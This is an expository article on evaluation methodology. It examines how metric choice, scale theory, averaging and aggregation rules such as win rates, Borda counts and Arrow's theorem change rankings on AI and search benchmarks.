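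Only four of the ten categories passed the test, three of them by less than 0.01. The team matched categories by name, so "privacy" may cover different requests in different benchmarks. When they read the responses that divided the scorers most, they often found borderline cases, such as a response that explained how a harm occurs without giving usable steps, or one that refused but then discussed the topic. Scorers that check for ethical concerns may count these as unsafe, while scorers that check for practical help don't.

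### Metric choice compared with other causes

Several studies have examined whether the metric is the main reason that rankings change. Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, compared 16 systems that convert images of pages into text. They varied the pages, the way of matching a system's text to the reference, and the metric. They used BLEU and METEOR, which both compare words, and an edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Tau between the metrics' rankings ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, with an average of 0.78. Afolabi and Lee conclude that rankings were more stable across metrics than across pages or matching methods. The winner still depended on the metric, as dots.ocr came first on edit distance, while Youtu-Parsing came fourth on edit distance and first on BLEU and METEOR.

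The format of the reference answers had a much larger effect. The benchmark stores the same annotations in two formats, JSON and Markdown, which divide a page into blocks differently. When the evaluator matched texts block by block, tau between the rankings from the two formats averaged 0.33. GLM-OCR ranked second with one combination of format and matching method and 13th with another, while RolmOCR went from 14th to fifth. When the evaluator compared each page as one long text, tau rose to 0.77. Comparing whole pages avoids a problem with block matching, where a correct paragraph can score close to zero if the evaluator pairs it with the wrong block.

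Rankings from different benchmarks for the same subject provide a comparison. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 language models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and calculated each benchmark's average tau with the others in its subject.

| What changed | Source | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong image labels corrected | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 0.90 |
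| Metric, for translation (BLEU to BERTScore) | Lu and colleagues | 0.83 |
| Scanned pages instead of digital ones | Afolabi and Lee | 0.80 |
| Metric, for page conversion | Afolabi and Lee | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Whole benchmark, same subject | Qian and colleagues | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| Judge, from Gemini to Claude | *Pinned and Still Unstable* | 0.42 and 0.64 |
| Type of document | Afolabi and Lee | 0.48 on average |
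| Reference format, matched block by block | Afolabi and Lee | 0.33 on average |

The rows come from different fields and different sets of systems, so small differences between them mean little. The comparison within the page-conversion study also favours the metrics somewhat, because all three scored the same pages and chance affected their rankings in similar ways. Each type of document has its own pages, so the rankings would differ a little even if the type didn't matter. With only 16 systems, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for edit distance and BLEU runs from 0.46 to 0.87.

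The metrics in this study are also similar, because each compares two strings of text. Edit distance and BLEU don't differ in purpose the way accuracy and macro recall do. The study therefore doesn't show how much a ranking would change under a metric that checked, for example, whether the numbers in a table were correct.

Whether the metric is a minor cause also depends on what counts as part of it. The final formula alone mattered less than the reference format in page conversion, and less than the threshold in relation extraction. But a system's score depends on the whole procedure, including how the evaluator reads, matches and marks its answers. In these studies, the larger reversals often come from the steps before the formula, which papers are less likely to describe.

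Scores can also change for reasons other than the marking. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini's score on a materials-science benchmark fell from 74% to 38% when the model could no longer use tools. It also reports that changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points on the benchmarks it examined. Tool access and the prompt affect what the model does, so changing them can alter a ranking under any metric.

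In anomaly detection, where algorithms look for unusual cases such as network intrusions, the choice of data and settings seems to affect an algorithm's rank more than the metric does. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven algorithms on 690 datasets and measured how much their ranks changed with the selection of datasets, the algorithms' settings (hyperparameters), the random seed and the metric. The datasets and hyperparameters had the largest effects, the metric had a smaller one and the seed had almost none. The study used only two metrics, AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, so a wider choice might have changed the ranks more.

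The best and worst algorithms differed by only 1.5 places in average rank, and five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the settings. Trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one where a competitive algorithm won. The weakest algorithms gained little from a favourable choice of settings, with one coming first in only one of 1,016 and another in none. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which makes the ranks more stable, and testing several hyperparameter settings for each algorithm.

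## When scores can meaningfully be averaged

Almost every ranking discussed so far depends on an average of item scores. In an average, a gain of 0.1 on one item offsets a loss of 0.1 on another, wherever on the scale the two changes occur. Averaging therefore makes sense only if equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality. Search engine researchers have disagreed for years about which metrics meet this condition, and their main example is reciprocal rank.

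### Four kinds of scale

The dispute concerns the representational theory of measurement, in which a scale maps relations among things to relations among numbers. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, explain the idea with rods. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join them end to end. Length in metres reflects both relations, because the longer rod gets the larger number and the joined rod gets the sum of its parts' numbers. Length in feet does this equally well. The theory calls a change from one such scale to another a permissible transformation.

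In 1946 S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types. Each type in the table preserves everything the types above it do, and allows the same summaries plus one more.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Permissible transformations | Example | Summary it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are in the same class | Any one-to-one relabelling | Telephone country codes | Most common value |
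| Ordinal | Order | Any increasing function | Places in a race | Median |
| Interval | Relative sizes of differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
| Ratio | Ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Geometric mean |

In a race, the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of the third runner. The places 1, 2 and 3 show the order but not the gaps.

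A statement is meaningful, in the theory's sense, if it stays true or stays false under every permissible transformation. Even an absurd claim, such as that a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane, is meaningful because it is false in both metres and feet.

Ferrante and colleagues show how a summary can fail this test. Suppose five temperature readings in Paris are 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36°C, and five in Rome are 1, 2, 4, 15 and 34°C. Rome has the higher mean in both Celsius (11.2 to 10.4) and Fahrenheit (52.2 to 50.7). But the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five readings, is higher for Paris in Celsius (5.40 to 5.27) and higher for Rome in Fahrenheit (48.2 to 46.7). Celsius and Fahrenheit are only interval scales, so comparing geometric means on them isn't meaningful. Comparing ordinary means can fail in the same way when the scale is only ordinal.

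### A reversal with reciprocal rank

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, or 0 if no result is correct. It suits searches where the user reads down the list and stops at the first correct result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the first correct result | 1 and 10 | 2 and 2 |
| Reciprocal ranks | 1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | **0.55** | 0.50 |
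| Mean position (lower is better) | 5.5 | **2** |

Both metrics score position 1 above position 2 and position 2 above position 10, but the gaps between the scores differ. A is one place ahead of B on the first query and eight places behind on the second. Under reciprocal rank, the lead adds 0.5 and the deficit subtracts 0.4, so A has the higher mean. The same is true under any scoring rule with a larger gap between positions 1 and 2 than between positions 2 and 10.

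If we know only that higher positions are better, the scale is ordinal and either rule is permissible, so it is not meaningful to say that either A or B is better on average. Some comparisons are still meaningful. A system with correct results at positions 1 and 5 has a higher mean than A under every rule that gives higher positions higher scores, because it does as well as A on one query and better on the other.

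Reciprocal rank also caps how much one bad result can lower a system's mean. A would still lead B, with a mean of 0.5005, if its second correct result were at position 1,000. If that result were missing, the two systems would tie.

### The dispute over interval scales

Reciprocal rank falls as much when the first relevant result drops from first place to second as when it drops from second place out of the results entirely. Norbert Fuhr objected to this property in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (2018), a list of errors in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale and that researchers shouldn't average it.

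According to Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020 that Fuhr's reasoning would rule out many other metrics that are useful in practice, even if theory doesn't justify them. He also asked why users could never value results the way reciprocal rank does.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr developed the objection into a formal theory. They treat the page of search results as the thing to be measured, and require the possible pages to satisfy an axiom called solvability. If the gap between one pair of pages is smaller than the gap between another pair, there must be pages that lie the smaller distance inside each end of the larger gap. Reciprocal rank fails this test. On a page of three results it can only be 1, 0.5, 0.33 or 0. The gap between 0.5 and 0.33 is 0.17, which is smaller than the gap between 0 and 1, so the axiom requires pages that score 0.17 and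 0.83, but none exist. Only metrics whose possible scores are equally spaced can pass.

Their remedy, which they call intervalization, converts a metric in four steps:

1. List every possible results page of a fixed length. If each of ten results is either correct or incorrect, there are 1,024 pages.
2. Score each page with the original metric.
3. Sort the distinct scores from lowest to highest.
4. Replace each score with its place in that order, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

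With ten results per page, the conversion leaves the reciprocal rank scores for first and tenth place at 1 and 0.1 but raises the score for second place from 0.5 to 0.9. B's mean becomes 0.90 while A's remains 0.55, so B now ranks above A.

In 2021 Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr compared original and converted metrics on several standard test collections. On average, the conversion changed about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly, so the spacing of scores matters in practice. That 25% would be an error rate for the original metrics only if the converted scores were known to be right.

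Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, points out that converting reciprocal rank to evenly spaced scores amounts to scoring by position alone. A drop from 99th place to 100th then lowers the score as much as a drop from first to second, which few users would accept. The number of results per page can also change which system scores higher after the conversion. Suppose one system puts the correct result first on one query and misses it on another, while a second system puts it seventh both times. With ten results per page, the converted metric favours the first system by 0.50 to 0.40, but with 20 it favours the second by 0.70 to 0.50. Reciprocal rank favours the first system at both lengths.

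Craswell and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They run MS MARCO, a group of search benchmarks whose leaderboards use mean reciprocal rank. They think a metric should measure relevance as users perceive it, so it does no harm if no page can score exactly 0.17. But they see no reason to believe that equal gains on current metrics match equal gains in perceived relevance, and they recommend studying real users to develop metrics with that property.

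They also tested whether averaging gives stable results. They split the queries into random halves 100 times and checked whether both halves led to the same conclusion about each pair of systems, including whether the difference was significant. For document search scored by reciprocal rank, the conclusions matched 91% to 93% of the time with means, depending on the significance test, but only 80% to 81% of the time with medians. This is a practical reason to prefer means, but it doesn't resolve Fuhr's objection. Both halves used the same scoring rule, so if the rule spaces the scores wrongly, both can lead to the same wrong conclusion.

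### Professors' salaries

Moffat's main example concerns a university with four grades of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, but the salaries can. If the university has ten professors and pays them $8,250 a week in total, their average salary is $825. This average is meaningful even though the four salaries are unequally spaced and no professor earns $825. Moffat argues that scores for search results can be averaged in the same way, provided the researcher can defend them as a measure of usefulness.

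Ferrante and colleagues replied in December 2022 that a good reason for choosing certain numbers doesn't show what type of scale they form. They said Moffat had ignored the solvability axiom and confused the technical sense of "meaningful" with the everyday one. They applied the same standard to the salaries and concluded that nobody can compute the mean.

Moffat (2023) reports in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* that he then asked Ferro about this case by email. Ferro confirmed that averaging is inappropriate if these four salaries are the only ones possible. Moffat points out a strange consequence of this rule, which is that a university could average salaries of $700, $800, $900 and $1,000, but not if it raised the lowest by one dollar.

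Moffat seems to be right about equal spacing. Rods of 1, 2 and 4 metres fail the solvability axiom, because there is no rod of 3 metres, but their mean length is still 2.33 metres. Ferrante and colleagues cite a theorem that an interval scale exists if a set of things satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't follow that no interval scale exists when the set has gaps.

Ferrante and colleagues accept a version of the rank-biased precision metric that gives half a point for a correct first result, a quarter for a correct second result, and so on. Moffat observes that when a query has only one correct result, this metric also treats the drop from first place to second as equal to the drop from second place to not appearing at all. Ferrante and colleagues reply that one scale has to serve every query, just as the same ruler is used for small trees and tall ones. But by the same reasoning, a scale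 of usefulness could include values that no results page receives.

Ferrante and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask what the numbers represent. Usefulness has no accepted unit, unlike salary or the length of a rod. In a 1953 parable by Frederic Lord, a statistician averages the numbers on football players' shirts. Moffat quotes its remark that numbers "don't remember where they came from". Both sides cite a later analysis of the parable by Scholten and Borsboom. As Ferrante and colleagues explain it, the averages are evidence about whether someone tampered with the machine that issued the numbers, but they measure nothing about the players. The same mean can therefore be sound for one purpose and unsound for another.

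The dispute has affected which papers conferences accept without requiring changes. Moffat reports that in November 2022 the chairs of a European conference on information retrieval asked senior reviewers to check papers against a set of guidelines. According to one guideline, reciprocal rank is hard to interpret as an interval scale, which averaging would require.

### When a mean score is an expected benefit

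The case for averaging is strongest when a score already expresses the benefit to a user. The mean score is then the average benefit, and the expected benefit of a similar query chosen at random. Moffat imagines a search company whose research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a page with the correct result in first place, 0.5 cents for second, 0.33 cents for third and 0.25 cents for fourth. In a sample of ten queries, the correct result comes first five times, second once, third three times and fourth once. The company could expect to earn 6.75 cents from these queries, or 0.675 cents per query, and the mean reciprocal rank is also 0.675.

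This argument is sound if its premise is true, but the premise assumes an interval scale, on which the score rises by equal amounts for equal increases in benefit. The evaluator still has to show that the score does this. Reciprocal rank, for example, implies that a user does equally well with a system that always puts the correct result second and one that puts it first half the time and misses it the other half. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two such systems.

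Simpler preference tests provide less evidence. In experiments by Sakai and Zeng, which Moffat cites, people compared two results pages and said which was more relevant. Such comparisons can show that a metric puts pages in the right order, but not that the gaps between its scores are right. The pricing study is hypothetical, and neither Moffat nor his critics present data showing that real users value positions in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Moffat himself says he isn't a great fan of reciprocal rank.

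Benefits must also be comparable between queries. In the example with A and B, A does better on the first query and B on the second. If the second query matters more than 1.25 times as much as the first, B provides more total benefit, even if reciprocal rank describes the benefit of each position perfectly. The same problem arises between users. Moffat treats what people would pay as a measure of usefulness, but a cent may mean more to one user than to another. As he points out about salaries, a $50 raise might be worth as much to a junior professor as a $100 raise is to a better-paid colleague. The average payment measures what the company will earn, but it measures average usefulness only if a cent is worth the same to everyone.

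When we average benefits, we also assume that they add up across queries. If a single bad result makes a customer switch to another search engine, A's result at position 10 could cost the company far more than reciprocal rank implies. The test queries also have to resemble those that users will make, or the mean is an expected benefit for a different group of users.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which system has the higher mean, so evaluators can compare means without knowing which score represents zero benefit. They do need to know this to say that one system is twice as useful as another. Moffat argues that search metrics have ratio scales because a page with no correct results scores zero. But such a page also wastes the user's time, so its benefit may be below zero.

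### Averaging accuracy

Accuracy avoids much of this difficulty because each item has only two possible scores. Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for a wrong answer and 7 for a right one, instead of 0 and 1. Each system's mean becomes 3 plus four times its accuracy, so the ranking stays the same. The same holds for any two numbers, as long as right answers score higher than wrong ones. Comparing means is therefore meaningful even if we know only that a right answer is better than a wrong one.

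The proportion correct is also a count divided by the number of items. Moffat calls counts absolute measurements because counting something, such as the children in a family, requires no choice of unit. If one model answers ten more questions correctly than another on a test of 100, that is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on any theory of ability. The evaluator would still have to argue separately that all the questions matter equally.

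With three possible scores, the ranking can again depend on the gaps between them. Suppose graders give 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a partly right one and 1 for a right one. A model with one right answer and one wrong answer ties with a model that has two partly right ones. If a partly right answer deserves 0.3, the first model has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.3. If it deserves 0.7, the second does, 0.7 to 0.5. Anyone who averages partial credit or essay grades therefore has to justify the gaps between the scores, as with reciprocal rank.

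Even when every answer is either right or wrong, the number of correct answers doesn't show how much a model's ability has grown. Suppose model X improves from 50% to 62% on a test and model Y improves from 85% to 95%.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 50% to 62% | 85% to 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | **12** | 10 |
| Share of errors removed | 24% | **67%** |
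| Gain in log-odds | 0.49 | **1.21** |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy and log-odds put the four results in the same order, but which model improved more depends on the scale. To determine which model's ability improved more, a researcher needs evidence that equal steps on one of these scales correspond to equal steps in ability. Item response theory, which estimates models' abilities and the difficulty of questions together, is one way to construct such a scale.

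The same doubt applies to the six imaginary models in the earlier example of emergent abilities. Their scores rose evenly on single steps and sharply on exact match, but neither pattern shows whether ability itself grew steadily.

A user may care only about the number of correct answers, since ten more can be equally valuable whether the model started at 50% or 85%. A researcher who wants to know whether progress is slowing also needs to consider the proportional drop in errors. A model that goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95% gains fewer points the second time, but it halves its errors both times.

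## Combining several tasks or metrics into one ranking

A leaderboard that covers several tasks needs a rule for combining the scores into one ranking, even when the average on each task is meaningful. The rule matters more when different systems lead on different tasks, and hardly matters if one system leads on almost every task. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard of seven Arabic-language tests, a model from Arabic.AI had the highest mean score and led on six of the tests. Arabic.AI helped produce the leaderboard.

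HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards stopped adding evaluations in June 2026, but their scores remain public. In September 2025, CRFM published results for 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs. The table shows the five models with the highest mean scores and the place each would take under four ranking rules.

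| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in many documents | **0.88** | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Linking facts across documents | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Multiple-choice questions on a novel | **0.97** | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Summarising a novel | **0.174** | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
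| Finding one reply in a long conversation | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.216 | **0.256** | 0.215 |
| Place by arithmetic mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Place by mean after rescaling | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Place by geometric mean | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Place by mean win rate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Rescaling here gives the best of the 11 models on each task a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. GPT-4.1 ranks first under every rule, but which of three models comes second depends on the rule. The four runners-up are close enough that noise could also change their order.

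### Arithmetic, rescaled and geometric means

The arithmetic mean treats a point on one task as worth a point on any other, and it gives each task the same weight however many items the task contains. In *Average Column*, DaytonaPhil called the average on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard statistically invalid. The organisers replied that they wanted to average over capabilities and saw each task as one block. That is a reasonable choice of weights, but it makes an item in a 100-item task count ten times as much as an item in a 1,000-item task.

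When tasks are weighted equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. The best and worst of CRFM's 11 models differ by 0.35 on linking facts but by only 0.066 on summaries. Going from worst to best on linking facts therefore adds 0.07 to a model's mean across tasks, while doing the same on summaries adds 0.013.

Evaluators often rescale scores before averaging them. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes one method, which subtracts the score expected from random guessing and stretches the remaining range to 0–100. Suppose system A scores 80% on a two-choice test and 40% on a test with open answers, while system B scores 70% and 52%. B has the higher mean, 61 to 60. Guessing gets 50% on the first test and 0% on the second, so rescaling changes A's scores to 60 and 40 and B's to 40 and 52. A now leads by 50 to 46, because rescaling has doubled its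 lead on the two-choice test.

Rescaling by the best and worst scores, as in the table, makes the ranking depend on which systems are included. Llama 4 Maverick narrowly outranks Gemini 2.0 Flash when the range comes from all 11 models. When it comes from only the five models in the table, Gemini leads by 0.28 to 0.23.

The geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, so it treats equal percentage gains as equal. Multiplying every system's score on one task by the same number therefore doesn't change the ranking. Tasks with low scores have more influence than they would if the scores were added. Palmyra X5 leads GPT-4.1 mini by 0.048 on the conversation task, but that is 23% of GPT-4.1 mini's score, and it lifts Palmyra to second place. A system that scores zero on any task has a geometric mean of zero.

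Switching from accuracy to error rates can also reverse a ranking based on geometric means. If system A scores 98% and 50% on two tasks and system B scores 80% and 70%, B has the higher geometric mean accuracy, 75% to 70%. But A has the lower geometric mean error, 10% to 24%. Arithmetic means avoid this problem because the mean error is always 100% minus the mean accuracy.

### Mean win rate and the pool of systems

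A system's mean win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. It uses only the order of the systems on each task, so it can combine accuracy with seconds or bytes without a common scale, but it ignores how much one system beats another by. GPT-4.1 mini falls to fifth in the table largely because seven models beat it on the questions about novels, five of them by 0.07 or less.

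Pairwise rankings that count only wins ignore how much better one output is than another, so they can hide rare but serious failures. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) added long random strings to 5% of the outputs in a text-generation test. Average scores based on edit distance put the altered models near the bottom, but a ranking based on pairwise wins hardly changed. An average is safer when one terrible answer does a lot of harm. Levtsov and Ustalov find pairwise comparison more useful where quality is hard to score, as with generated text.

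Win rates have another weakness, which is that the order of two systems can depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on two of three tasks, so A ranks first when they are the only two systems. Then C and D join. The order is A, B, C, D on the first two tasks and B, C, D, A on the third. Each system gets one point for every rival it beats on a task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
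| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | **7** |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B now leads by 7 to 6, though neither A nor B has changed. C and D finish between them on the third task, the only one where B beats A, so B outscores A there by three points instead of one. This method is called the Borda count, and without ties it always gives the same ranking as mean win rate.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found real cases in HELM's MMLU results where adding one model reversed the order of two others. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average position on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 came fifth. When they added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Opus dropped to fifth. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding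 it lowered Opus's rank on response time by one place and didn't change GPT-3.5's. Adding one model could reverse the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

HELM originally used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics. Its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on the pool of models. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe this change in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* and give an argument against it. They asked how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on, by training a model on the test data, for that model to rank first. They assumed that cheating produces a perfect score on the chosen tasks and does not affect the rest.

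To rank first on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, a typical model would have to cheat on 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under mean win rate. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, it would have to cheat on 16 subjects under the mean and 44.5 under mean win rate. The mean is easier to rig because a few large gains can raise it a lot. A model that trails by an average of 5 points over 24 tasks needs 120 more points to catch up, which it could get from two tasks where it now scores 40% by raising each to 100%. Under mean win rate, the most it can gain from a task is first place on that task, however high its score. Under either rule, few models are close enough to the top to reach first place by cheating on only a few tasks. Cheating on five would be enough for about 1% of the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard under the mean and 0.5% under mean win rate.

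### Majority comparisons can go in a circle

Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time and prefers the one that wins on more tasks or metrics. In the example with four systems, A still beats B by two tasks to one, whatever C and D do. But the results for different pairs may not fit together into a ranking. Suppose accuracy ranks three systems A, B, C, speed ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B. Gordienko and colleagues found exactly this pattern in MMLU's formal logic questions:

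| | Accuracy | Response time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (A) | **65%** | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 (B) | 49% | **0.32 s** | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 (C) | 40% | 0.41 s | **1.00 byte** |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and speed, and C beats A on speed and brevity. The team found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, although it searched many combinations of models and metrics.

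An evaluator can break the circle by giving the most important metric extra votes, but here the resulting ranking can't be a compromise between the metrics. To reverse any of the three results, one metric must outweigh the other two together, and that metric then determines every comparison by itself. For example, with three votes for accuracy and one each for speed and brevity, the order is A, B, C, the same as the accuracy ranking.

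When the votes come from users, majority counts also don't show who disagrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that two very different populations can produce identical counts for every pair of models.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids all such problems. For benchmarks, the theorem applies when at least two metrics or tasks each rank at least three systems. No rule can then satisfy all of these conditions:

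- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** The result is always a complete ranking without circles, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** If every metric ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how each metric orders X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no single metric whose preferences the result always follows.

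Mean win rate violates independence, and pairwise majority violates social ordering. Ranking by accuracy alone violates non-dictatorship. Declaring a tie whenever the metrics disagree also violates social ordering. Suppose one metric ranks three systems X, Z, Y and another ranks them Y, X, Z. The rule ties X with Y and Y with Z, so a consistent ranking would also tie X with Z, but the rule must put X above Z because both metrics do.

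The theorem rules out a perfect method for benchmarks that keep only rankings. A leaderboard of this kind may still contain no contradictions, since the combinations of rankings that cause them may not occur in its data.

The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic means because they use the size of each score as well as the order. The difference between A's mean and B's doesn't depend on any other system, and a ranking by mean can't be circular. But the evaluator has to decide how much a difference on one metric is worth on another. In the formal logic example, leaving length aside, GPT-4 is 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 but takes 0.17 seconds longer. GPT-4 is therefore the better choice for a user who would give up less than about 9 points of accuracy to save a tenth of a second. GPT-3.5 is worse than Qwen1.5 on both accuracy and time.

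A poor choice of scale can let one task dominate the combined ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to dictatorship in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. For example, if an evaluator combined accuracy as a fraction with time in milliseconds, time would decide almost every comparison.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't say how large these problems are in practice, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of real benchmarks. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models:

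diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. To find Σ, we add up each model's positions over all tasks, then sum the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with four systems, the totals are 6, 5, 8 and 11, so Σ is 21 and diversity is 0.53.

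Sensitivity is how far an irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. Zhang and Hardt used a different kind of change for each type of benchmark:

- Seven cardinal benchmarks average the scores. For these, the change was to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. An algorithm searched for the most disruptive combination, and could keep as little as 1% of a task's labels, or even less.
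- Eleven ordinal benchmarks use win rates. For these, the algorithm started with the top 20% of models and added whichever of the others disturbed their order most.

Among the cardinal benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixes mathematics, science and common sense:

| | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
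|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For the cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of reversed pairs, and 0.77 when it was measured as the largest move. For the ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50, respectively.

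Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because no change of weights can reverse a pair of models if every task ranks them identically. Zhang and Hardt also plotted two artificial extremes, a benchmark that repeats a single task and one with random scores, which probably strengthen the correlations. Replacing 99% of a task's labels almost removes the task, so it is debatable whether that change is irrelevant. Someone who cares about mathematics would want the ranking to change if the mathematics test disappeared. When the algorithm had to keep at least half of the labels on every task, it reversed only 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though it still moved one model by 45% of the maximum.

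### When a consistent ranking exists

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns in which pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions:

- **Single-peaked:** The models fit along a line on which each metric has one favourite, and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
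- **Group-separable:** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups that no metric mixes. Each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- **Near-consensus:** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a consistent ranking only if the number of metrics is odd. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. In the circle above, each model comes last on one metric. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, a different model came first on each of accuracy, speed and brevity, but one version of GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

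The team tested 83 sets of three to nine models on all 57 MMLU subjects, comparing them on accuracy, time and length. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 3,825 of the 4,731 cases, or 81%. Another 140 cases had no full order, but one model beat all the others.

The 81% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rough calculation suggests that random rankings would give a consistent order about 80% of the time over the same mix of sets. Of the 83 sets, 60 contain only three or four models, and small sets rarely produce circles. By the team's figures, three random rankings give a consistent order 94% of the time with three models and 68% with five. The metrics gave a consistent order much more often when they measured similar things. Three versions of accuracy did so every time, and two versions of accuracy with one measure of efficiency did so 99.9% of the time.

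Response times can vary between runs, so the team also checked whether small changes in them could alter the result. The table shows the share of the 3,825 consistent cases in which the result stays the same under every combination of changes within the given range.

| Change in each model's time | Same winner | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| Up to 5% | 92.4% | 80.9% |
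| Up to 10% | 85.5% | 67.3% |

Changes of up to 10% could alter the full ranking in a third of cases, but the winner in only one in seven. The winner was also more stable than the full ranking when the test questions were redrawn, staying the same in 87.1% of redraws compared with 75.6% for the full ranking. A buyer who needs only the best model can therefore rely on these results more than someone who needs the full ranking.

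Where no consistent order exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the model that beats all the others or, if there isn't one, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets, comparing seven standard classification methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Forty datasets gave a full order and another 21 gave a single winner. Of the remaining 19, all but one gave a shortlist of fewer than seven methods.

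### What a leaderboard can publish

A leaderboard loses the least information when it publishes every system's score on every task. Stanford CRFM did this, so anyone can check that GPT-4.1 ranks first on the long-input tasks under all four rules. But this leaves readers to choose how to combine the scores, and a reader faced with 57 subjects will probably just average the scores.

If a leaderboard gives a ranking, it should also state the weights and how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. The long-input tasks each have 20% of the weight. If the conversation task had more than 28% and the others shared the rest equally, Palmyra X5 would overtake GPT-4.1 mini for second place. It would overtake GPT-4.1 for first place only if the conversation task had more than 68%. GPT-4.1 therefore stays first for most users, but a small difference in priorities can change which system is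 second.

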